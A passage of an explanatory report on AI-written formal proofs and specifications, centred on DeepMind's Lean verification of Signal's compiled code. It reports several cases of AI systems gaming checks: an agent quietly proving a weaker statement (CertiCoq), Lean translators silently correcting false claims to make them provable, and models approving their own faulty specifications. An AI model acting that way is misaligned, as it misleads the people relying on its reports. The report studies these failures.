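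Keles also argues that correct behaviour is easier to define for a database than for a user interface, which depends on taste and on what users want. Crash freedom avoids that difficulty because a crash is almost always wrong, so it is a good first property to prove across many libraries. However, a messaging app that never crashes can still send a private message to the wrong person.

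## Signal: proving secrecy and authenticity of a compiled messaging program

A proof that no stranger can read or forge a private message has to cover the cryptography and the attacker as well as the code. Google DeepMind attempted this for Signal, a messaging app whose encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports machine-checked Lean proofs about compiled code from libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The proofs cover conversations between two people. In the system, also called AlphaProof Code, AI agents help write the specifications and then write the proofs.

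### The handshake

Signal's handshake, PQXDH, lets Alice agree on a secret with Bob even while Bob's phone is off. It builds on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 23, Alice picks the secret 7 and publishes 5⁷ = 17, while Bob picks the secret 3 and publishes 5³ = 10. Alice computes 10⁷ = 14 and Bob computes 17³ = 14, so they share 14 without having sent it. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 10 has to recover one of the exponents, which is the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy modulo 23. On the elliptic curve that Signal uses, ordinary computers cannot feasibly solve it, but a large quantum computer could.

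Bob's phone uploads a bundle of public keys to Signal's server in advance. The bundle contains a long-term identity key, a medium-term prekey, some one-time prekeys and a key for a post-quantum method. Bob's identity key signs the medium-term prekey and the post-quantum key. As Symbolic Software (2026) explains, Alice's phone fetches the bundle, checks the signature and mixes four Diffie-Hellman values, or three if Bob has run out of one-time prekeys. Since 2023, the handshake has also included a random secret that Alice's phone encrypts with Bob's post-quantum key. The result is the first root key:

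root = KDF(DH(A, P), DH(E, B), DH(E, P), DH(E, O), s).

A and B are the identity keys of Alice and Bob, P is Bob's medium-term prekey, O is a one-time prekey, E is a key that Alice creates for this handshake, and s is the post-quantum secret. KDF is a key derivation function, whose output looks random to anyone who lacks even one of the inputs.

The secret s protects against an attacker who records messages today and tries to decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. That computer could work out all four Diffie-Hellman values from the public keys, but not s. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) notes that authentication in PQXDH still relies on the discrete logarithm problem, so an attacker who already has a quantum computer during the handshake could pose as Bob.

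### A new key for every message

After the handshake, the Triple Ratchet gives every message its own key. Its simplest part turns a chain key c into the next chain key and a message key m:

(cₙ₊₁, mₙ) = KDF(cₙ).

The phone then deletes the old keys. Nobody can run the function backwards, so a thief who copies c₅₀ cannot compute the first 49 message keys.

But the thief could compute all the later keys. To prevent this, the phones keep exchanging new Diffie-Hellman keys and mix each new shared value into the root key, from which new chains start. Once they mix in a value the thief cannot compute, the thief cannot compute the keys that follow. The third part, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), which Signal announced in October 2025, does the same with post-quantum keys.

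The handshake and the ratchet together have to provide four guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the attacker can do | What must still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Read, block and alter everything on the network | The attacker learns nothing about a message's content |
| Authenticity | The same | Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's only if Alice's phone sent it |
| Forward secrecy | Also steal the keys now on a phone | Earlier messages stay secret |
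| Post-compromise security | Steal the keys, then lose access to the phone | New messages are secret again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys |

Two phones can have several sessions with each other, each with its own keys, and a layer called Sesame decides when to create a session and which one to use. Said and colleagues explain that Sesame's error handling rules out some stronger forms of post-compromise security, the ability to recover after keys are stolen. The conversation as a whole can remain compromised after one session recovers, even if a theorem about the ratchet within that session is true.

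### Symbolic proofs

The DeepMind team used two kinds of security proof, which describe the attacker differently. A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. It represents messages as expressions instead of bytes, such as enc(m, k) for the message m encrypted with the key k. The attacker controls the network but can only apply a fixed list of rules. One rule lets the attacker derive m from enc(m, k) and k, but no rule lets the attacker derive anything from enc(m, k) alone, so the attacker can neither guess a key nor exploit a slight weakness in a cipher. A message is secret if the attacker cannot derive it by applying the rules in any sequence.

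Such proofs are good at exposing mistakes in a protocol's logic. Symbolic Software gives an example in Verifpal, its tool for learning protocol analysis, using the older handshake without s. A single question mark in the model makes Alice stop if the signature on Bob's prekey is wrong. Without it, an attacker can replace Bob's prekeys with ones whose secrets the attacker knows, and then compute every input to the root key except DH(E, B). If the attacker later steals the secret half of Bob's identity key, they can compute that input too and read Alice's old messages, so forward secrecy fails even with perfect ciphers.

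A symbolic model can represent a quantum computer with one extra rule that derives a secret Diffie-Hellman key from the public one. In their analysis of Signal, Said and colleagues include an attacker who can break Diffie-Hellman. DeepMind's result about quantum attackers is also symbolic. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it shows that the handshake's secret stays safe from a future quantum attacker.

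### Computational proofs

A computational proof works with actual strings of bits and lets the attacker run any efficient algorithm. It puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, which cannot be zero because anyone can guess a key by luck.

Cryptographers define secrecy through a game. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties*, part of a Lean formalization of PQXDH, contains a typical definition. The attacker controls the network and can steal long-term keys and obtain the keys of other sessions. A coin toss then decides whether the attacker receives the real key of one session or a random string, and the attacker has to guess which it is. The key is secret if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

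A freshness condition excludes trivial wins, such as asking for the key of the session under test. The condition differs for each guarantee. For forward secrecy, the attacker may steal long-term keys after the session has ended. For post-compromise security, the attacker may steal keys before the session, as long as the phones have since exchanged new ones.

The proof changes this game in small steps. The first step might replace a shared Diffie-Hellman value with a random one. An attacker who behaved differently after the change would offer a way to break Diffie-Hellman, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this with an advantage above some tiny number ε₁. The next step replaces the output of the key derivation function with a random string, at a cost of at most ε₂. The attacker now gets a random string whichever way the coin fell, and wins exactly half the time. In the original game,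 therefore,

|Pr[attacker wins] − ½| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

A proof about a whole messaging protocol has many more steps, and the terms usually grow with the number of sessions. With 2⁴⁰ sessions (about a trillion), each adding at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit would be 2⁻⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. Lean can check that the inequality follows from the assumptions, but not that Diffie-Hellman is hard to break, which nobody has proved.

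DeepMind's computational proofs cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet. EconoTimes reports that they address confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. If the attacker had a quantum computer, ε₁ would no longer be small and the bound would be useless.

The guarantee against quantum attackers is much narrower than the others because it covers only the secrecy of the handshake and assumes perfect cryptography. Signal added SPQR so that conversations could also recover from a theft when the attacker has a quantum computer. The theorems EconoTimes describes do not prove that they can recover this way.

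### From the design to the machine code

Researchers had been analysing Signal's design for a decade. A researcher at Symbolic Software (2026) recalls analysing a model of it in 2016 with ProVerif, a symbolic tool. *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol* examined the older handshake and ratchet, using a description of the protocol extracted from the code. When Signal introduced PQXDH, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) analysed it with ProVerif and a computational tool, CryptoVerif, in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*. They found several issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve the protocol.

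Such a proof does not show that the program follows the design. A programmer could forget the signature check, and the theorem about the design would still be true. Said and colleagues addressed this gap by recording what Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web do as they run and comparing each step with a formal model. Building the WhatsApp model and running the experiments took just three person-weeks, but the method can detect errors only in recorded runs.

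DeepMind's theorems instead apply to every run that their assumptions allow. The team wrote a small command-line program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages, and linked it with libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a VPNLab article, identifies the code as version 0.105.4 of libsignal and the SPQR library, which the team compiled for 64-bit Arm Linux with the standard Rust compiler. As with xv6, the proof is about the compiled instructions, so it does not depend on the compiler. The team did not modify libsignal's code, whereas the liblzma researchers had to rewrite parts of their decoder.

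Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The qualifiers matter because Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocol implementations in Arm and RISC-V machine code. According to the VPNLab article, DeepMind makes the broader claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol by any method. That claim is harder to defend because Cryspen had already worked on SPQR's implementation, as Bhargavan (2025) describes in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*.

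The proof has about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the paper. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over six million, and its web description gives "over three million lines", both of which are correct as minimums.

Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the code at 560 KB. If this is the compiled size, the program has at most about 140,000 instructions, since each takes four bytes, and the proof has at least 46 lines per instruction, compared with about 33 for the crash-freedom proofs and 180 for xv6.

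### Who wrote the specifications and who checked them

Anthropic and Theorem could use fuzz harnesses as specifications, but there was no ready-made specification for the forward secrecy of an Arm program. DeepMind's researchers therefore worked with several AI models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs.

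AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This prevents an agent from quietly proving a weaker statement, as Claude did in the CertiCoq project.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted Lean, which contain the specifications and the model of the Arm processor. This is about as much as a reader of the xv6 theorem has to trust.

After writing the proofs, the agents audited them and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind calling this a massive time saving. One commenter on the post asked who would ever read six million lines, when a paperback has about 10,000. By that measure, the whole proof would fill 650 paperbacks and the trusted part fewer than three.

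People need to read the trusted part closely. The 1% that the agents marked is a less reliable guide to what to read, because if the agents overlook a flaw in a definition, a reviewer who reads only the marked passages will miss it too.

The project took four calendar weeks, and its paper has nine authors. Google told Wired that the method needs a lot of computing power, according to the VPNLab article, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

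### Restoring two old bugs

A specification can look right and still allow the failures it should exclude. To test theirs, the researchers reintroduced two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test copies of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the agents had missed an argument. If S(r) means that run r is secure, the two results have these forms:

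current program: for every run r, S(r)

program with the old bug: there is a run r for which S(r) is false.

If someone removed libsignal's signature checks, for instance, the insecure run would be the attack from the Verifpal example, in which the attacker swaps Bob's prekeys and later steals the identity key. A proof that this run is possible would show that the specification detects the bug.

The test also guards against vacuous theorems. A theorem whose conclusion is trivially true, or whose assumptions can never hold, would also be true of the buggy program, so nobody could have refuted it. Each refutation shows that the modelled attacker is strong enough to exploit the bug and that the outcome is a breach under the specification.

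But two bugs are a small sample. A specification that detected only half of all such bugs would pass a two-bug test a quarter of the time. The test involved at most two of the project's ten theorems, and none of the computational ones. The test would be more convincing if outsiders chose more bugs after the team froze the specifications.

Wired, in a passage Schneier quotes, reports that AlphaProof Code "correctly" identified the old vulnerabilities. The researchers already knew about these bugs because they had restored them, though Wired's wording could suggest a search for unknown ones. They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

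### What the theorems leave out

Key generation is the most important omission. The security definitions assume that secret keys are random. If a faulty generator could produce only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all, and the theorems would still be true.

The theorems also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. CryptoProver's separate proof about Curve25519-dalek supports part of this assumption, but it is a Verus proof about Rust source code, so it cannot be combined directly with a Lean proof about Arm instructions. The theorems do not cover leaks through timing or power consumption.

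The command-line program uses only part of libsignal. The team left group chats for future work, and the proof does not cover people who use Signal on several devices. The team also did not verify the Android and iOS apps. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, but an app could still expose a message after decrypting it, for example in a notification, and someone who controls the phone can read the screen.

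The proof also leaves out Signal's servers. Alice receives Bob's public keys through a server, and Symbolic Software points out that every guarantee fails if an attacker swaps the identity keys on the way. Users can detect a swap by comparing a "safety number", but they have to do this themselves.

The servers also hold some information that message encryption does not protect. A November 2026 report by anoni.net describes a subpoena from the previous month that named four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over the account's creation time and last connection date.

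The proof will also need updating for new versions, as the xv6 proof did. Said and colleagues tested a version of Signal Desktop from April 2026, which used libsignal 0.88.1. By November, DeepMind had verified libsignal 0.105.4.

### Memory safety

Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties in their summary: forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy. Memory safety is not among them. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, writes that the project never checked for crashes or memory leaks.

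The theorems still exclude some memory errors indirectly. If a malicious message could make the program copy a secret key into its reply, the program would violate confidentiality, so a proof about the machine code has to rule this out. But the four guarantees don't rule out a stray read that reveals nothing or a message that crashes the program. Proving that the program never crashes would need a separate theorem, like those that Claude proved for the 123 libraries.

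Users of libsignal rely mainly on the Rust compiler for memory safety. Cryspen's earlier verification of SPQR adds a proof in F* that its Rust code never panics.

### How people described the result

Ehren Kret, who is chief technology officer at Signal, said the proofs had made the team more confident that its code keeps its privacy promises. Much of the news coverage made stronger claims. The VPNLab article cites a 9to5Mac report headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure".

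The proof shows that no bug in the verified code can break a particular set of rules that people wrote down first. Ganglani is right that this does not mean Signal has zero bugs, but also tells WhatsApp users that an AI has just audited the mathematics behind their chats. DeepMind did not examine WhatsApp's software, which uses its own modified version of libsignal. Said and colleagues found undocumented differences between the two versions.

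DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check them. As of 14 November, four days after the announcement, anoni.net had found no independent reproduction.

Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes another project, Signal Shot, a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and Rust code. The project uses Aeneas, the tool that translated SymCrypt's Rust code into Lean. A proof about the source code, rather than the compiled program, would apply to Signal on every type of processor, provided that the compilers are correct.

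The Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean* contains a symbolic theorem about the handshake, but its proof is incomplete. The theorem covers forward secrecy and resistance to attackers who record messages now and decrypt them later. Once the proof is complete, researchers could compare two formal accounts of what Signal's handshake should guarantee. If the accounts disagree, one of them may contain a mistake.

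## Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the theorem is the one people need. DeepMind's researchers therefore tested their specifications by restoring old bugs in Signal. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post from the verification company Runtime Verification, lists two questions a checker leaves open: whether the formal model matches the code, and whether the specification matches what people want. A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning its assumptions can never hold or its conclusion rules nothing out.

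### The model, the intent and the empty theorem

In ZooKeeper, a service that helps groups of servers coordinate, servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. Claude Sonnet wrote a model of this election in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, an article by the researchers who tested Claude, describes two ways the model differed from ZooKeeper's code.

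ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server. Claude's model added every vote to a set, so if a server voted for itself and later for a neighbour, the model could count both votes.

The other difference was in how servers handle messages from later election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The model allowed a server to process a message only if the server had already reached the message's round, so it ruled out a step that occurs routinely in real elections.

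It is more dangerous for a model to leave out some of the code's behaviour than to add to it. If a model includes everything the code can do, plus some extra runs, a proof that all its runs are safe also covers the code, and the extra runs can only make the proof fail. But Claude's model leaves out every election in which a server catches up with a later round, so a bug in that step would go unnoticed.

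An accurate model doesn't help if the specification states the wrong property. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. An AI-written contract required the result to have the same length as the shortest list, but not to be in the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the answer [9]. Verus accepted the program and its contract, and would also accept a program that always returned a list of zeros of the right length.

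In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) show how a theorem becomes vacuous. They gave Kimina, an AI model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is already 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. When the claim had the right answer, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

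A conclusion can also be trivially true. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, meaning that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows a Lean version with the quantifiers swapped, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and a proof of either looks like a success.

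### What testers found in verified software

Researchers had found such gaps in human-written proofs long before AI systems wrote any. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

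Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the failures were therefore model gaps, in which the proof relied on a false assumption about the surrounding software. Similarly, nine of the thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs were in unverified code.

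Compiler testing allows a direct comparison between verified and unverified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

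CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, also had bugs at first, in a part the proof did not yet cover. But the researchers found no errors in its verified optimizations of the kind they had found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they could no longer get to generate wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent trying.

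One of CompCert's bugs was in its model of the PowerPC processor. For a function with a lot of local data, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof was valid for an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction.

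In both studies, verification removed nearly all errors from the part it covered, and the remaining bugs were in its assumptions. This is a good result for people who write the assumptions carefully, but in 2026 AI systems often write them too.

### Why memory safety needs one specification and logic bugs need many

For memory safety, writing the specification takes almost no work. The condition on buffer positions is the same whether a program handles invoices, video frames or keys. No programmer wants an access outside the buffer, so the condition matches every programmer's intent. Experts can write it once, as part of a language's definition or a memory-error detector, and every later proof can use it. Anthropic and Theorem could therefore prove a theorem of the same form about 239 different programs.

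A missing permission check is different. The Verus function below returns invoice number `i` if it belongs to the user who asks for it:

```rust
fn get_invoice(db: &Vec<Invoice>, user: u64, i: usize)
    -> (result: Option<Invoice>)
    ensures
        result matches Some(inv) ==> inv.owner == user,
{
    if i < db.len() && db[i].owner == user { Some(db[i]) } else { None }
}
```

Suppose the programmer forgets the check `db[i].owner == user`. The function still reads only inside the list and never crashes, so a proof of memory safety or crash freedom would pass. But any customer could read all the invoices by trying one number after another. With the `ensures` line, Verus would reject the function if the check were missing.

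Whether that line is right depends on the business. If its accountants need to see every invoice, the specification is too strict. It is also too weak, because a function that always returns `None` satisfies it. And it does not require `user` to be the person who logged in. If the calling code copies `user` from the request, an attacker can enter someone else's number, and the theorem remains true.

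Some rules need only a little information about each program. HACL*'s developers mark which values are secret, and one general rule covers every routine. A company could require every function that reads customer data to call a central permission function first. A tool could check this everywhere, but someone would still have to define who has permission.

In a December 2026 study, Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, testing them on known bugs and in a search for new ones. The simplest methods worked best. Language models can therefore often work out an unwritten rule well enough to notice that a program breaks it.

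In an earlier Anthropic project, an AI agent read a program's type annotations, documentation, function names and comments, inferred properties that should always hold, and wrote them as tests that ran on many generated inputs. Such properties could also serve as draft specifications.

A rule has to be much more accurate to exclude all bugs than to find one. If a model guesses a rule and finds a violation, a developer can check whether it is a real bug, so a wrong guess wastes a few minutes. In a proof, a wrong rule becomes part of the guarantee. The reasoning is also circular when the code is the main evidence for the rule. If `get_invoice` lacks the ownership check, a model that reads it may conclude that the function is meant to return invoice number `i`, and then prove that it does.

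The same difference explains a result that Tolmach and Klaus discuss. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software kit's code in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. The fixes are valuable even if the descriptions were inaccurate, because developers can confirm each bug in the code itself, but a proof that no bugs remain would depend on the descriptions being accurate.

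### AI-written specifications for programs

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents turn an English description into a correct specification. It used 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the agent had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 to write a precondition and a postcondition.

The researchers then ran each specification on an average of about 230 test cases of four kinds: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break one another's solutions. A specification passed only if it correctly accepted or rejected every case.

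Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%. The failed specifications omitted conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. The researchers looked at 187 problems that have only one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. A specification has to separate all right answers from all wrong ones, while a program only has to find one right answer, by any method that works.

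AI judges missed many of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191 (25.7%), although a test case showed that each was wrong. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a specification may repeat the error when reviewing it.

Wang and colleagues studied contracts that AI systems had written along with their proofs. They collected 13,716 attempts at 762 tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 that contained a usable program. They checked each accepted contract for vacuity, ran it on test cases and compared it with the task's reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

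That figure overstates the number of errors, because many contracts failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to the reference. The test cases, which usually give a concrete counterexample, rejected 23.6%. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were also old by late 2026. The more lasting result is that systems whose proofs Verus accepted more often did not consistently write better contracts. A benchmark that counts accepted proofs can therefore give a higher score to a system whose contracts guarantee less.

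### Silent corrections in Lean

Cornish and colleagues tested whether AI systems preserve mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. Three language models judged that, on average, 97.8% of the changes had worked, and people checked a sample. Eight AI systems translated the original and altered steps, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If a false step became a provable theorem, the translator had silently corrected it.

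All four models trained specifically for translation into Lean often silently corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it significantly less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialized models learned this from training, which rewards correct Lean proofs.

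In security work, a silent correction can hide the flaw that someone wanted to find. If a designer wrongly believes that a protocol keeps a message secret, and the translator adds an assumption that makes the claim true, the proof will seem to confirm the designer's belief.

Feedback from a proof assistant can encourage the same behaviour. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and repairs each translation until it compiles. Experts found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student multiplied matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the statement, so the system fixed the student's error, despite instructions to keep the original meaning.

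Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the effect on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and search tools, produced a translation that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus quote these figures as 89.5% and 60.5%.) People reviewed the 67 compiling translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

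The researchers also switched the agent's tools on and off. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. The agent used the messages to write valid Lean, but the result did not always express the original statement.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review found real errors in only 4 of them. However, Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of that review, including for its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the high error rates of earlier models are a poor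 guide to the systems of late 2026.

### Reciting a textbook in TLA+

*SysMoBench* (Cheng et al., 2026) tests whether AI can model existing software. It covers eleven systems, including ZooKeeper, the database etcd, and several locks from an operating system. Each model the AI writes must compile and run, reproduce steps recorded from the real program, and satisfy properties that the program should have.

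The team started the project after Claude wrote a TLA+ model of etcd that looked polished and passed the usual tools' checks. The model was essentially the one in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the published method that etcd uses to keep its servers in agreement. It contained almost nothing specific to etcd's code, so a proof about it would have been about Raft as published rather than etcd's implementation.

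According to SIGOPS, leading language models score nearly 100% on syntax but average about 46% on agreement with the recorded steps and 41% on the required properties. They do well on simple locks and badly on distributed systems. Specula, an agent the same team built for this task, reads the program's source and now gets full scores on both agreement and properties. The weakness was temporary, as it was in Lean, at least for the systems in the benchmark.

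### Human and AI review

People can read a specification even when nobody can read the proof, and every large project of 2026 relied on people to review its specifications. However, Zhang and colleagues' results show that reviewers of formal statements miss errors and disagree with each other. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of one sample. In another sample, the majority approved a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

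A formal translation can easily look right but mean something different from the original. A textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation looks the same, but when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's mathematical library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the assumptions, although it doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to know the definitions behind the formula.

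Strict AI judges can reduce the work. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if two models from different companies both gave it at least 9 points out of 10, and people agreed with about 96% of the acceptances. GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse when it reviewed its own work, though the tasks were different.

The judges' rejections become less useful as the writers improve. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of correct specifications and 10% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so 8% of its rejections are right. A person who has to read twelve rejections to find one error may stop reading carefully.

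Comparing specifications from several models can show a reviewer where to look for errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, the reference contract for finding the smallest number in an array forgot to require that the number be in the array. Eleven AI-written contracts, from five models, included this requirement. After the researchers added it to the reference, ten of the eleven were provably equivalent to the corrected version. They found 36 probable defects among 61 references that looked suspicious for similar reasons. But different models can share a misunderstanding, so their agreement doesn't prove that a specification is correct.

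### Mechanical translation

A tool such as Aeneas translates every program by the same fixed rules, so it cannot model the Raft paper's protocol when given etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that correcting an error in a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting an AI-written model fixes only that model. Researchers can also prove the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler.

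An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. SysMoBench does something similar for TLA+. It cuts a recorded run into steps, each with a before and after state, and tests whether the model allows each one. This shows which operation is wrong, but only if the recording contains it. In one run, the recorded program never used a particular way of acquiring a lock, so the benchmark could not test that part of the model.

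Mechanical translation makes the model match the code, but it doesn't check whether the code does what its developers intended. It would translate `get_invoice` just as accurately if the ownership check were missing.

### Running the specification

Verus specifications are logical statements that developers normally cannot execute. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns many of them into ordinary Rust functions, which return true or false for a given input and output.

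Suppose a program should find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only some position containing 20 also accepts 3. Testing the specification on the wrong answer 3 reveals the omission, which a test on the right answer would miss.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8% on tests that included invalid inputs and wrong outputs, but would have scored 76.6% on tests with only valid inputs and correct outputs. Official test values for cryptographic algorithms are mostly correct outputs, so they can catch a specification that rejects the right answer but may miss one that accepts wrong answers.

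Someone also has to know the right answer for each test, which is easy for a sorting function and harder for a permission rule. But a product manager who cannot read Verus can still decide whether an accountant should see invoice 17, and a developer can then run the specification on that case.

### Planted bugs

Another test is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. If `get_invoice` still passed verification without its ownership check, its specification would be incomplete. DeepMind's version of this test, which restored bugs in Signal, was strong because it included proofs that the altered program was insecure.

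Wang and colleagues planted errors in contracts to find out how well test cases detect them. They made 943 changes and proved that each one altered the contract's meaning.

| Change to the contract | Effect on the guarantee | Changes that the tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | Covers fewer inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Weaker postcondition | Promises less about the output | 334 of 415 |
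| Weaker precondition | Covers more inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Stronger postcondition | Promises more about the output | 0 of 72 |

The tests missed every stronger postcondition because the program satisfied the extra condition, so no run could violate it. Such changes rarely matter for security. The dangerous changes are in the first two rows, where a proof covers less than people think. The tests caught 725 of those 809, or about 90%.

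Some of the misses were due to carelessly chosen test inputs. In one task, the change deleted the condition N > 0. The test set contained invalid inputs, but each also violated a remaining condition, so the contract rejected them anyway. Detecting a deleted condition requires an input that violates only that condition. Planted errors are also simpler than many real ones. The researchers deleted or altered conditions that someone had already written, which reveals little about requirements that nobody thought of.

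### Proving that the assumptions can be met

Vacuity is the only gap a tool can detect without knowing what people want. A tool can rule out an impossible precondition by finding one input that satisfies it. For Kimina's theorem, searching for a natural number x with 3ˣ = 5 would have exposed the problem. Similarly, one output that violates a postcondition shows that it isn't empty.

These checks are easy to run, but they detect only extreme cases. Wang and colleagues found 104 vacuous contracts among the 7,081 that Verus had accepted, about 1.5%. The contract for the shortest list is not vacuous, since it rejects lists of the wrong length.

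The example also has to be realistic. An empty buffer with an offset and length of zero satisfies the precondition of `read_bytes`, so the precondition can be met. But this example would still satisfy the precondition if a mistake made zero the only permitted length. A developer should therefore also show that the precondition holds for a typical call.

A system that runs continuously needs an example of a whole run. In the TLA-Verus case, the proof that a protocol never has two leaders at once held only because clusters of two or more machines could never elect a leader. A second theorem, that some run of such a cluster elects a leader, would have been impossible to prove. Proving it for a correct specification requires only one example run, so it is usually much easier than proving the theorem about all runs.

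## Checking a proof that nobody has read

Nobody is going to read 6.5 million lines of Lean or 180 million lines of Rocq, so people who accept such proofs rely on a checker. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, any theorem it accepts follows from its definitions and axioms, even if a language model or an attacker wrote the proof. The recipient still has to trust the checker and understand what the theorem states.

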